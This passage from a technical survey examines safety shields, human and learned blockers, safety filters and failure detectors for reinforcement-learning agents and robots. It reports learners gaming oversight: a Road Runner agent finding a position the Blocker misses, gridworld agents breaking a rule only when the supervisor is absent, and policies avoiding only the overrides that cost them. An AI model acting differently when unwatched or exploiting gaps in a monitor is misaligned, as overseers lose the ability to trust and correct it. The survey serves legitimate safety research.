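The label on these figures, "violations per episode", can't be literal, because an episode can contain at most one violation. The figures are counts over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks, and the percentages above are those counts divided by 5,000.

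Any learner would have zero violations behind the permanent shield, so the two zeros there are no evidence about the learner. The result for sudden removal is more informative. In the runs shown in the reward plots, Carr and colleagues switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes. If they did the same in the runs behind the table, all 1,867 violations occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, so the learner broke the safety rule in nearly half of them.

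The reason lies in how the learner updates its policy. The results in the table come from an algorithm called REINFORCE, which makes the actions taken in an episode more probable if the episode earned a high reward and less probable if it earned a low one. The network gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and the shield restricts the choice to a set $A_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}} e^{z_b}}.$$

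This formula does not include the score of a hidden action, so no reward directly changes that score. The score can still drift because all the actions share one network, but training does not steer it toward the correct value.

Suppose two allowed actions have scores of 2 and 0, and a shield hides an unsafe action with a score of 1. With the shield in place, the learner takes the allowed actions 88% and 12% of the time. When the shield is removed, those probabilities fall to 67% and 9%, and the learner takes the unsafe action the other 24% of the time, even though its policy hasn't changed.

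To remove the shield gradually, Carr and colleagues applied it with a probability $p$ that fell from 1 to 0. Whenever the shield was off, the unsafe actions were available again and their scores were included in the formula. A learner that took one could receive the penalty for it, which in Obstacle is 1,000 points for hitting a trap. The algorithm then lowered the score of the action that led to the penalty. There were few violations during training partly because the shield was still on much of the time, so the five violations afterwards are better evidence. A small number of real mistakes seems to be enough for a learner to learn most of what the shield had kept it from learning. Orseau and Armstrong's proof similarly requires that the overseer sometimes fail to interrupt.

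The table also counts against the strongest version of the pessimistic prediction. After learning, the learner whose shield was removed abruptly had half as many violations as the learner that never had one. It had by then spent thousands of episodes unprotected, so blocking alone doesn't explain the result, but the early protection evidently did no lasting harm. Carr and colleagues think the protection helped because the shielded learner had already found the reward. In Obstacle, a learner moving at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it can't crash and reaches the exit after about 47.

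One of their side experiments separates the effect of having information about unsafe actions from the effect of training on them. They gave an unshielded learner in Obstacle its ordinary observation, the list of positions it might be in, and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed. A shielded learner with only the ordinary observation still earned far more reward. The unshielded learner received the list of allowed actions at every step, but it had to learn from its own rewards what the list meant.

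*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared several systems that monitor a learner and step in to keep it safe, and concluded that training with these systems "always runs the risk of forming dependence" on them.

### A human overseer in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a human overseer and penalised every blocked action. Their method has three stages.

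1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and sends a safe one instead, and the learner receives a penalty. The log keeps each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
2. The developers train an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting needless blocks in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible.
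3. The Blocker replaces the person and oversees the learner at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. It never switches off.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic. A last-moment change of action can avert any of the three outcomes, so the person didn't need to play well.

| Game | "Catastrophe" | What happens to a blocked action | Result under the Blocker |
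|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | "Up" replaces it | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The learner shoots its own barriers | The same move, without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The learner dies on Level 1 | The learner must choose again | Deaths per frame fall from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking didn't seem to slow learning, since blocked learners improved faster than unblocked ones and ended with higher scores.

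The Blocker is a failure detector trained on logged interventions, as in case (a) of the robot-arm example, so its performance is direct evidence about the optimistic prediction. In Pong, 120 labelled catastrophes were enough to train a Blocker that missed none. It also worked on learners that were not part of its training, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

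In Road Runner the first Blocker failed. A learner in this game can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1 than by moving on to the harder Level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner began running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. That position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of a learner with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The human labels had been less reliable than they seemed. The Blocker had also been accurate for the errors of an early policy but became inaccurate once the policy changed, especially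 because the learner earned points by finding errors it missed.

### Why the Pong learner kept trying

The Blocker's success doesn't mean the learner had learned to avoid catastrophes. Long after mastering Pong, it still attempted a blocked action about once every 100 episodes. Saunders and colleagues thought it might be picking bad actions by chance, since it chose partly at random, or forgetting what it had learned. To test this, they removed the randomness, stopped further learning, or did both.

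| How the learner chooses | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly at random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Without the randomness, the rate of attempted catastrophic actions was higher while the learner was still learning, but it fell when the learning was stopped. Saunders and colleagues therefore attribute the repeated attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on other things. A learner that avoids the bottom of the screen receives no more penalties there, so its updates all come from ordinary play. Those updates gradually change the shared network until the forbidden move becomes probable again. The learner then tries it, receives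 a penalty, and the cycle repeats. In the trained network, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

The evidence for forgetting is good, but the zero in the last row may depend on timing. Setting the learning rate to zero freezes the policy as it is at that moment, and the probabilities swing so widely that a policy frozen at another moment might have scored worse.

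Blocking can't be the sole cause of the repeated attempts, because a learner that experienced real catastrophes didn't develop lasting avoidance either, at least with these algorithms. Saunders and colleagues trained this learner for comparison. After the human phase, it received the same kind of penalty, but nobody blocked its actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward it could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. Its catastrophes became much rarer, but in all three games the rate levelled off above zero.

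A more recent method, *FAITH* (2026), addresses forgetting by storing earlier unsafe and near-unsafe moments and continuing to train on them as the learner's behaviour changes. However, it uses these moments to train the safety filter and the model that estimates danger. The policy that carries out the task has no safety term in its objective, so the memory of past errors remains outside the policy.

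### The cost of labelling rare catastrophes

The better the learner behaves, the longer a person must watch to see an error. Saunders and colleagues put this in a formula for the time $C$ that the person spends:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and the untrained learner attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations. That gives

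$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over four hours. After about 200,000 frames, the learner had mostly stopped trying, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with a learner that already behaved this well, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 110 days of watching without a break. In eight-hour shifts that is 333 working days, all to teach a classifier that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

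The estimate also assumes that the learner eventually tries every kind of error, which it may not. In Space Invaders, the learner starts on the left. After a few penalties for shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and rarely went under the other two. It had generalised from its corrections by avoiding those areas, which was safe but left the Blocker with no examples from the other two barriers. The person would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect them, so the researchers started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

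Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the amount of human oversight needed. A developer could use a learner that deliberately seeks out catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them, or call the person only when the learner nears unfamiliar territory. The second option needs a way to recognize unfamiliar situations that never misses a new kind of catastrophe, so it requires much of the self-monitoring that the labels were meant to provide.

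### Varying the penalty with the same safety filter

The grid and Atari experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) come much closer to doing so in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained controllers for a small simulated drone with a safety filter, which is a shield for continuous movements. The filter uses a model of the drone to predict its motion 20 steps ahead. If a proposed command would take the drone outside the limits, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the drone inside them.

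The drone had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure itself, so following the path perfectly meant breaking a limit. At each step, the controller earned up to one point for being close to the path, minus a penalty for the filter's correction:

$$r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2.$$

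The penalty grows with the size of the correction, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The researchers tried four values of $\alpha$ and measured each controller's score, excluding the penalty, with and without the filter. The maximum score was 250.

| Weight of the penalty, $\alpha$ | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
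| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the four controllers performed almost the same. With it off, the two trained with weak penalties could hardly follow the path, while the two trained with strong penalties flew as well as before. All four had trained with the same filter, which kept violations to about 0.2% of training steps, so the difference comes from how heavily the reward penalized each correction. Each score comes from five training runs and is noisy (the standard deviation without the filter is about 50 points at $\alpha=10$), but the gap between weak and strong penalties is around 180 points.

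The score measures how well the drone follows the path, not how safely it flies. Without the filter, every controller broke the limits at least some of the time, although those trained with heavier penalties did so less often. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

Many designers plan to keep the safety filter on after training, which gives the learner less need to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without information about its filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. The proof covers the policy and filter together, so it gives no reason to expect the policy to be safe without the filter or to detect when the filter is blocking an unsafe action.

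Even without an explicit penalty, a learner may learn to avoid triggering the filter if overrides put it at a disadvantage. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to cross the other's touchdown line, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter was part of the simulated world throughout training. An override at the wrong moment could make the robot lose the game, and they report that the policies learned tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides. These policies won 76.5% of their simulated games.

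Wu and colleagues then added the same filter to policies that had trained without it. Those policies became safer, by up to 22 percentage points, but their win rates changed by no more than about 7 points and stayed well below 76.5%. According to Wu and colleagues, such policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, and the constant interventions disrupt their play. The policies trained with the filter were always tested with it on, so it is unknown how they would behave without it. They may also have learned to avoid only those dangerous moves whose overrides would make them lose, because a robot has no incentive to avoid a dangerous move if the filter's replacement works just as well.

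Developers can also train the policy directly on the filter's corrections. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training the policy to imitate demonstrations and moving its output towards the nearest action the filter would allow. The aim is to make the policy itself safer, so that the filter has to correct it less. As in DAgger, though, the policy learns only which action to take instead, and isn't trained to detect that its original action was unsafe.

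If a learner is penalised for an unsafe action only when an overseer is present, it can learn to avoid the action only then. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early example, the absent-supervisor task. The learner loses 30 points for crossing a tile on a short cut to the goal, but only if a supervisor is present. This is the case in half the episodes, and the learner can see whether the supervisor is there. Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was absent. The researchers had expected this, because the reward favours exactly that behaviour.

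### Learning when to ask for help

In all the experiments so far, the overseer decides when to step in. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves that decision partly to the learner, which brings the task closer to self-monitoring. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. The learner chooses to play, which carries out the action, or to ask. At the same time, the overseer chooses to trust or to oversee. The overseer can change the action only if the learner asks and the overseer chooses to oversee.

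In the version they tested, both players receive the same reward. In their grid task, an unsafe action costs 50 points, while asking and overseeing cost 0.1 points each. If the overseer reliably steps in, and one ignores any detour this causes, asking is worthwhile when

$$50 \times P(\text{unsafe}) > 0.2,$$

that is, whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.4%. A request for help thus reveals whether the learner's estimate of the risk is above or below one threshold. It doesn't distinguish a 1% risk from a 90% risk, so it can't serve as a calibrated confidence.

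The researchers added lava to the grid after the fixed policy had learned to navigate it, and the policy's usual route ran through the lava. At first, about 15% of test runs ended in a violation. Within 2,500 rounds of training, this fell to zero, and the share of steps with an intervention fell from about 50% to 28%. The overseer didn't need to know a route, because its interventions only replaced the proposed action with a random safe one.

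Overman and Bayati then repeated the experiment with language models that use tools such as email and smart locks. They trained on 114 scenarios and tested on 30 others. In one scenario, a user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training, the learner asked for help at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. If we treat asking for help as a two-valued confidence score, its AUROC is about 0.98.

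That result shows excellent discrimination between risky and safe situations, which the researchers had marked when they built the scenarios. Each risky point carried only a probability of harm, so going ahead would often have turned out fine. A learner can do well here by noticing that an instruction is vague, without being able to tell whether a particular action it has chosen is wrong. The overseer was also a second language model, not a person.

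The learner found out when to ask by failing to ask and being penalized for the violations that followed, all in simulation. A reliable overseer who caught every unsafe action, whether or not the learner asked, would have removed that training signal. The learner would then have had no reason to ask, since asking was penalized and acting without asking would never lead to harm. To keep the incentive, the designers would have to penalize the learner for each blocked action, again combining a block with a penalty.

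### Safe behaviour without self-monitoring

Apart from the Blocker and the requests for help, these experiments measure only violations, attempts and points. All three can improve even if the learner still cannot recognise an error.

Carr and colleagues report one estimate that a learner made just before it failed. In Obstacle, reaching the exit earns 1,000 points, hitting a trap loses 1,000 and each move loses 1. At one point, an unshielded learner that couldn't tell which of several positions it was in valued a move south at about 784 points. Ignoring the small penalty for moving, this implies an 89% chance of reaching the exit. The learner moved south twice and hit a trap. One failure isn't enough to determine whether the estimate was calibrated.

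Carr's removal experiments would be well suited to testing many such estimates. A developer could record the learner's expected reward at every step after the shield is removed and check whether it drops before a violation. The 5,000 episodes would contain around 500 failures after sudden removal, which is plenty for estimating both calibration and AUROC, but only about five after gradual removal, which is too few.

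## Robots that learn to predict failure from human takeovers

Most of the blocking experiments measured only how a learner behaved. Robotics researchers have also built explicit failure detectors and tested their alarms. They did so because HG-DAgger, the takeover method described earlier, needs a person to watch the robot constantly. If the robot could call for help when it was about to fail, one person could look after several robots or do other work in between. Researchers have trained these detectors on quite different things, some of which have little to do with human correction.

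### Disagreement, doubt and risk

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a second network to the DAgger loop and called the method SafeDAgger. Their learner steered a simulated racing car from camera images, and the expert was a program that could read the position of every car. The second network uses the learner's image features to predict whether the learner's steering angle will differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. When it predicts a difference above the threshold, the expert drives. Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that roughly a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe.

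A learner trained only on demonstrations drove poorly alone, but it drove the three test tracks perfectly when the second network's predictions determined whether the learner or the expert steered. The expert was in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

However, SafeDAgger's labels mark disagreement with the expert rather than failure. They don't account for braking, so a learner that steers like the expert but doesn't brake for a stationary car counts as safe. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add that a large difference from the expert's action is harmless while a gripper moves through empty space, but precision matters during a grasp. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, drop the disagreement labels and call the expert when the learner strays too far from the states visited in expert runs.

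HG-DAgger gets its warning signal from the learner itself. The signal is the disagreement among several trained copies of the driving network (the "doubt" mentioned earlier), which tends to be large where training data are thin. Takeovers supply only the threshold, which is the average doubt at the moment of takeover across the last quarter of takeovers, when the policy was closest to its final form. To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started a simulated car in positions where the doubt was above or below it and let the finished policy drive.

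| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

Collisions were 12 times rarer and road departures 20 times rarer in the region that the threshold marked as safe. Some of that gap may have been easy to find, because the range of starting positions was 12 metres wide and the road only 6, so some of the high-doubt starts may already have been off the road. In a second test, on 40 random obstacle layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible one for separating free space from obstacles and roadside. Developers can therefore use takeovers to set the doubt threshold, but the doubt score itself doesn't depend on them.

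A detector can also learn from the robot's own movements. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, trained a network to tell a person's actions from a robot's. If the network classifies the actions as the robot's for enough steps in a row, the robot stops and asks the person whether it was about to fail. The threshold starts at 20 steps. It rises by one after each false alarm and falls by three each time the person has to step in without an alarm, because Ablett and colleagues consider a miss worse.

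They tested the detector on three simulated manipulation tasks by freezing the policy and letting 200 runs finish without help. It predicted failures better than chance in most cases. It did better than Kelly and colleagues' doubt score in some cases and worse in others, and more data didn't consistently improve it. The alarms also tended to come late. To be right more often than not, the detector needed at least 30 to 50 suspicious steps in a row, in tasks that lasted only 70 or 80 steps. The labels may be part of the problem, since they record who made each movement, so a robot's good movements get the same label as its bad ones.

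In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help when either its novelty or its risk is among the highest 1% of that signal's past values. Novelty is the disagreement among several copies of the policy, much like doubt in HG-DAgger. Risk is 1 minus an estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal. Hoque and colleagues train this estimate on demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own runs. A state that reaches the goal gets a value of 1, and every other state gets the value of the state that follows it, slightly reduced. Reaching the goal therefore raises the estimates for the steps that led to it, while a run that never reaches the goal raises none.

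In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 runs alone and in 20 of 20 when it could ask a person for help. About five of those 20 runs would otherwise have failed, so the requests apparently came in time, but the test is small. The robot also asked for help 1.35 times per run, although nearly three quarters of the runs would have succeeded without it. SafeDAgger's disagreement signal also did well on success with help, raising a much weaker policy from 24 of 100 runs alone to 17 of 20, with four requests per run.

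ThriftyDAgger's estimate of the chance of success shrinks with distance from the goal, so its risk score isn't a calibrated probability. If each step reduced the estimate by 1%, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps would have an estimated chance of only 37%, and a risk score of 63%. Hoque and colleagues need the score only to separate risky states from others, but it can be unreliable even for that. A later comparison with ThriftyDAgger found that a fixed threshold gave false alarms early in a task and missed failures towards the end.

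### A detector trained on the moments before takeovers

That comparison comes from *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023). Its system uses human takeovers as failure labels, so it needs no completed failures. It is the closest real counterpart to case (a) of the robot-arm example, in which the operator catches and logs every failure. ThriftyDAgger, by contrast, needs extra unsupervised runs to collect failures for its risk estimate, and such runs may be unacceptable where a failure does serious damage.

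The system has two learned parts besides the policy. The first is a model of future states. It compresses camera images and joint positions into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. The second is a classifier that sorts moments into three classes:

- failure, for the moments just before a person took over;
- normal, for the rest of the robot's own movement;
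- intervention, for the moments when the person had control.

Liu and colleagues observed that takeovers and failures often happen in similar states. Giving takeovers their own class, instead of using only two classes, made the classifier more accurate.

While the robot works, the system looks ahead before deciding whether to ask for help.

1. It generates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, by alternately letting the policy choose an action and predicting the resulting state.
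2. It measures how far the predicted states lie from anything in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is too large, it calls the person.
3. Otherwise, the classifier estimates the probability of failure in each future. If the average exceeds 0.6 for at least five of the last ten states, the system calls the person.

The person is called only to watch, and then decides whether to take over. Only a takeover adds failure labels, so if the person ignores a false alarm, the classifier isn't trained to treat that moment as dangerous.

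Liu and colleagues tested the system with a robot arm on two simulated tasks (nut assembly and threading) and two real ones (coffee pod packing and gear assembly). Each task had three rounds, with retraining after each. In round 1, a person monitored the robot throughout, because the classifier had no takeovers to learn from. From round 2, the person helped when the system signaled for help. The success rates below are for the robot and the person together. The other methods are ThriftyDAgger; PATO, which uses disagreement among policies and among predicted futures; and MoMaRT, which uses errors in reconstructing the camera image. They ran PATO and MoMaRT only in simulation.

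| Task and round | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger | PATO | MoMaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly, round 1 | Full monitoring | 86.6% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| Nut assembly, round 2 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 60.0% |
| Nut assembly, round 3 | 100% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Threading, round 1 | Full monitoring | 79.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Threading, round 2 | 93.2% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 76.0% |
| Threading, round 3 | 98.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
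| Coffee pods (real), round 1 | Full monitoring | 23.1% | Not run | Not run |
| Coffee pods (real), round 2 | 83.5% | 50.9% | Not run | Not run |
| Coffee pods (real), round 3 | 92.5% | 57.5% | Not run | Not run |
| Gear assembly (real), round 1 | Full monitoring | 44.0% | Not run | Not run |
| Gear assembly (real), round 2 | 80.0% | 62.0% | Not run | Not run |
| Gear assembly (real), round 3 | 82.9% | 70.0% | Not run | Not run |

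The number of interventions was similar across methods, so more help doesn't fully explain the higher success rates, but better policies could be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues' system and ThriftyDAgger each retrained the policy on data from their own rounds, and ThriftyDAgger had no fully monitored round. PATO and MoMaRT, which weren't designed for repeated retraining, used the data that Liu and colleagues' system had collected. In a further simulation test with the same round 3 policy throughout, the full system did better than either the novelty check or the failure classifier alone, so the classifier added something that the novelty check did not.

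Liu and colleagues also tested the alarms directly by comparing each detector's predictions with a person's takeovers. The person watched the robot throughout and took over whenever it seemed unsafe. The main measure was the number of time steps that both the person and the detector marked as failing, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

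| Task | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger | PATO | MoMaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.279 | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| Threading | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| Coffee pods | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Gear assembly | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.120 | 0.151 |

The detector trained on takeovers scored highest in all four tasks, but its agreement with the person was modest. If the person and the detector each marked one stretch of the same length, scores of 0.2 to 0.32 would mean that between a third and a half of each stretch overlapped. Its predicted failures were also closest in time to the actual takeovers in every task.

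This test scores the classifier against the operator's judgement, which is also what it learned from. Only one person supervised each task, so a high score could mean that the classifier had learned one operator's habits, including any needless caution. The success rates are better evidence that it predicts real failures, because whether a nut ends up in place is not a matter of judgement. Neither result shows whether the classifier's probabilities are calibrated.

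In the later rounds, the person steps in only when called, so failures the detector misses no longer lead to takeovers. Because failure labels come only from takeovers, these missed failures would be labeled as normal operation, as in case (d) when nobody logs the dropped parts. The fully monitored first round is therefore the best source of labels, provided the operator anticipates most errors.

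Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, also trained a detector to imitate human takeovers. The detector gives a high score to a robot action that differs substantially from the expert's action in the same state, and a low score to the expert's own action. Training then passes these scores back to earlier states, so the detector can warn before the mistake. In one of their driving examples, the car in front suddenly turns and the expert takes over, but the copies of the learner agree, so their measured uncertainty stays low. Takeover labels can expose this kind of confident error, which disagreement among copies misses.

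With 2,000 steps of expert help, the resulting policy completed 82% of its test drives alone, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. But the expert was another neural network, and in the initial training runs it took over according to a fixed rule based on how far its action differed from the learner's. The detector learned from labels based on the same rule, which is more predictable than a person deciding when to take over.

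### What a takeover records

A takeover records that a person was worried. If the operator of the metal-parts arm sees the gripper close slightly off-centre, whether they step in depends on the grip, but also on how expensive the part is, how they expect the arm to move next and how tiresome the controls are.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turned these considerations into a formula. Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if the robot moves in exactly the same way. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi_h$ the person's own policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy that the person believes the robot follows, and $k$ the effort of taking over. Then

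$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-k\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The person probably steps in if their own action would be better than the one they expect from the robot by clearly more than the effort is worth.

Suppose that with a glass jar, the person's own action is worth 3 points more than the action they expect from the robot, and taking over takes 2 points of effort. The chance of a takeover is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. With a plastic jar, the difference in value might be only 1 point, which lowers the chance to $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. If the jar is glass but awkward controls raise the effort to 4 points, the chance is also 16%. A detector trained on these takeovers would learn very different risks for the same movement.

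The robot's actual action doesn't appear in the formula, because the person has to decide before seeing it. Someone who wrongly expects the robot to swerve will take over even if its plan is sound. But the formula uses periods when nobody intervenes, which HG-DAgger leaves out of its training data. A person who leaves the robot alone probably thought its next action would be good enough.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people supervising a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on data from earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no takeover. This is evidence that takeovers have a structure that a plain classifier misses, at least when there is little data. But the method uses its predictions only to train the policy. The finished robot runs without the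 model of what the person expects, so it has no warning signal. Keeping that model would give a forecast of takeovers, the $q(x)$ of the earlier analysis, but developers would still have to find out how many takeovers were necessary.

The formula also covers only the current moment and assumes the person's expectations are accurate. It therefore can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw such delays while collecting driving data in a simulator. Some overseers reacted too slowly, some held back in case the car corrected itself, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because overseers come to trust it.

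Late takeovers make it hard to label when a failure began. If a person grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the mistake that sent it off course may have happened many seconds earlier. Labelling only the last second as failure would miss that mistake, but labelling the last ten seconds would include a good deal of sound driving. A fixed correction for reaction time, such as the 1.5 seconds that Sa and colleagues use, can't solve this because the delay between mistake and takeover varies.

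Zhu and colleagues instead ask the overseer, afterwards if necessary, roughly how much error they were tolerating. Their method compares pairs of driving segments. A segment that made a tolerant overseer step in must have been worse than one that a strict overseer let pass. If a strict overseer stepped in and a tolerant one didn't, the method can't tell which segment was worse, because the difference may lie in the overseers. From many such pairs, it learns a score for how bad each action is, without anyone having to identify the mistaken action. In simulated tests, it outperformed methods that ignore delay. Zhu and colleagues use the scores to train the policy, but a developer could also try them as a warning signal.

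### Letting the failure happen first

All these methods are meant to infer from a takeover what would have happened without it. In a simulator, developers can let the robot continue and see. For FailPoint-X, Li and colleagues let a robot policy fail and collected the corrections afterwards.

They ran one fixed policy on ten families of household and desk tasks, such as placing a book in a caddy or opening a drawer, and counted a run as a failure if it took more than 1.5 times as long as an average demonstration. For each of the 629 failures they kept, an annotator marked the interval in which the failure began, usually between half a second and two seconds long. For each training failure, the simulator restored the exact recorded positions from ten random moments in that interval. A person took control at each of these moments and tried to finish the task.

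This design records three things that an ordinary takeover does not. The outcome without help is known, so none of the corrected runs was a needless stop. The annotator watches the whole run before marking when the failure began, so the operator's reaction time does not affect the label. The person also starts from several moments in the same failure, and the log keeps unsuccessful attempts, so the data can show whether a rescue was still possible. About 89% of roughly 2,800 attempts succeeded.

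One person spent 5.4 hours on annotation and 14 hours in active control. A real robot can't go back to the moment before it broke a glass, so the method depends on a simulator realistic enough to produce the same errors. The method also starts only from failures, so to learn when a person would step in needlessly, the developers would also need takeovers from runs that were going to succeed.

Even a confirmed failure is an uncertain label. Li and colleagues took 240 failed runs that they had kept out of training and restarted the unchanged policy three times from the middle of each marked interval. It completed the task in 22% of these restarts. A longer time limit may explain some of these successes, but the policy's actions are also partly random, so the same moment can lead to success or failure. A calibrated detector would therefore give these moments an average failure risk of about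 78%, which can't be estimated from a single takeover or broken part.

The corrections taught the policy how to recover. After training on them, it completed 52% of the same tests, compared with 22.5% after an equal amount of further training on ordinary demonstrations. But its success rate on tasks started from the beginning fell from 44% to 14%. Li and colleagues attribute much of this drop to slow movements copied from the operator's controls, which left many runs unfinished at the time limit.

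FailPoint-X doesn't include a failure detector, but one of its training methods uses a model that judges actions. This model learned from clearly labeled examples, with recoveries ending in a reward of 1 and failed runs ending in a reward of −1. The researchers planned to train the policy more heavily on actions the model rated as better than expected, and they specified in advance that recoveries should get more weight on average than movements around a failure. Instead, the average weight was 1.5 for recoveries and 5.6 for movements around a failure. Much of the period around a failure comes before the error, so some of the highly rated actions may have been sound.

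A second result supports the same conclusion. When the policy proposed 32 actions and the model chose the one it rated best, the robot recovered in 41% of tests, compared with 52% when it took the first proposal. The difference is uncertain because it varied widely between tasks and comes from a single training run. Still, accurate labels of success and failure didn't make the model a reliable judge of the robot's own actions.

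Researchers have started to use restored states to test alarms as well. *RESCUE* (2026) returns a robot to saved points throughout a run and compares what happens with and without an intervention. It cites earlier evidence that interventions can rescue failing runs but also disrupt runs that would have succeeded. It therefore measures whether acting on an alarm lowers the expected cost of completing the task, given how common failures are and how much each intervention costs. This test is stricter than measuring overlap with a person's takeovers because it penalizes needless stops, which the overlap measure would treat as correct.

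Where failures do little harm, developers can avoid censored outcomes by letting every run finish. *ReAP* (2026) trains its detector on successful and failed runs by real robots folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. In the tests, the researchers recorded the detector's alarms but let every run continue, so each alarm had a known outcome. The detector's average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to failed and successful runs, was 0.80. This score can't be used to judge which kind of label works better, because the tasks and measures differ too much from Liu and colleagues'.

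A robot can also learn to ask for help without learning to predict failure. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train the decision to ask on how useful past interventions were and how much progress the robot made alone. In simulation and a study with real users, the resulting policy cut unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse. But a robot trained this way may stay silent when the risk of failure is high and a person can no longer prevent it, because help would not be useful.

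## Detecting errors without any correction labels

If an overseer catches every error but records none, the log shows only successes. The missing failures matter less if a developer can use those successes alone to train a detector that warns of failures.

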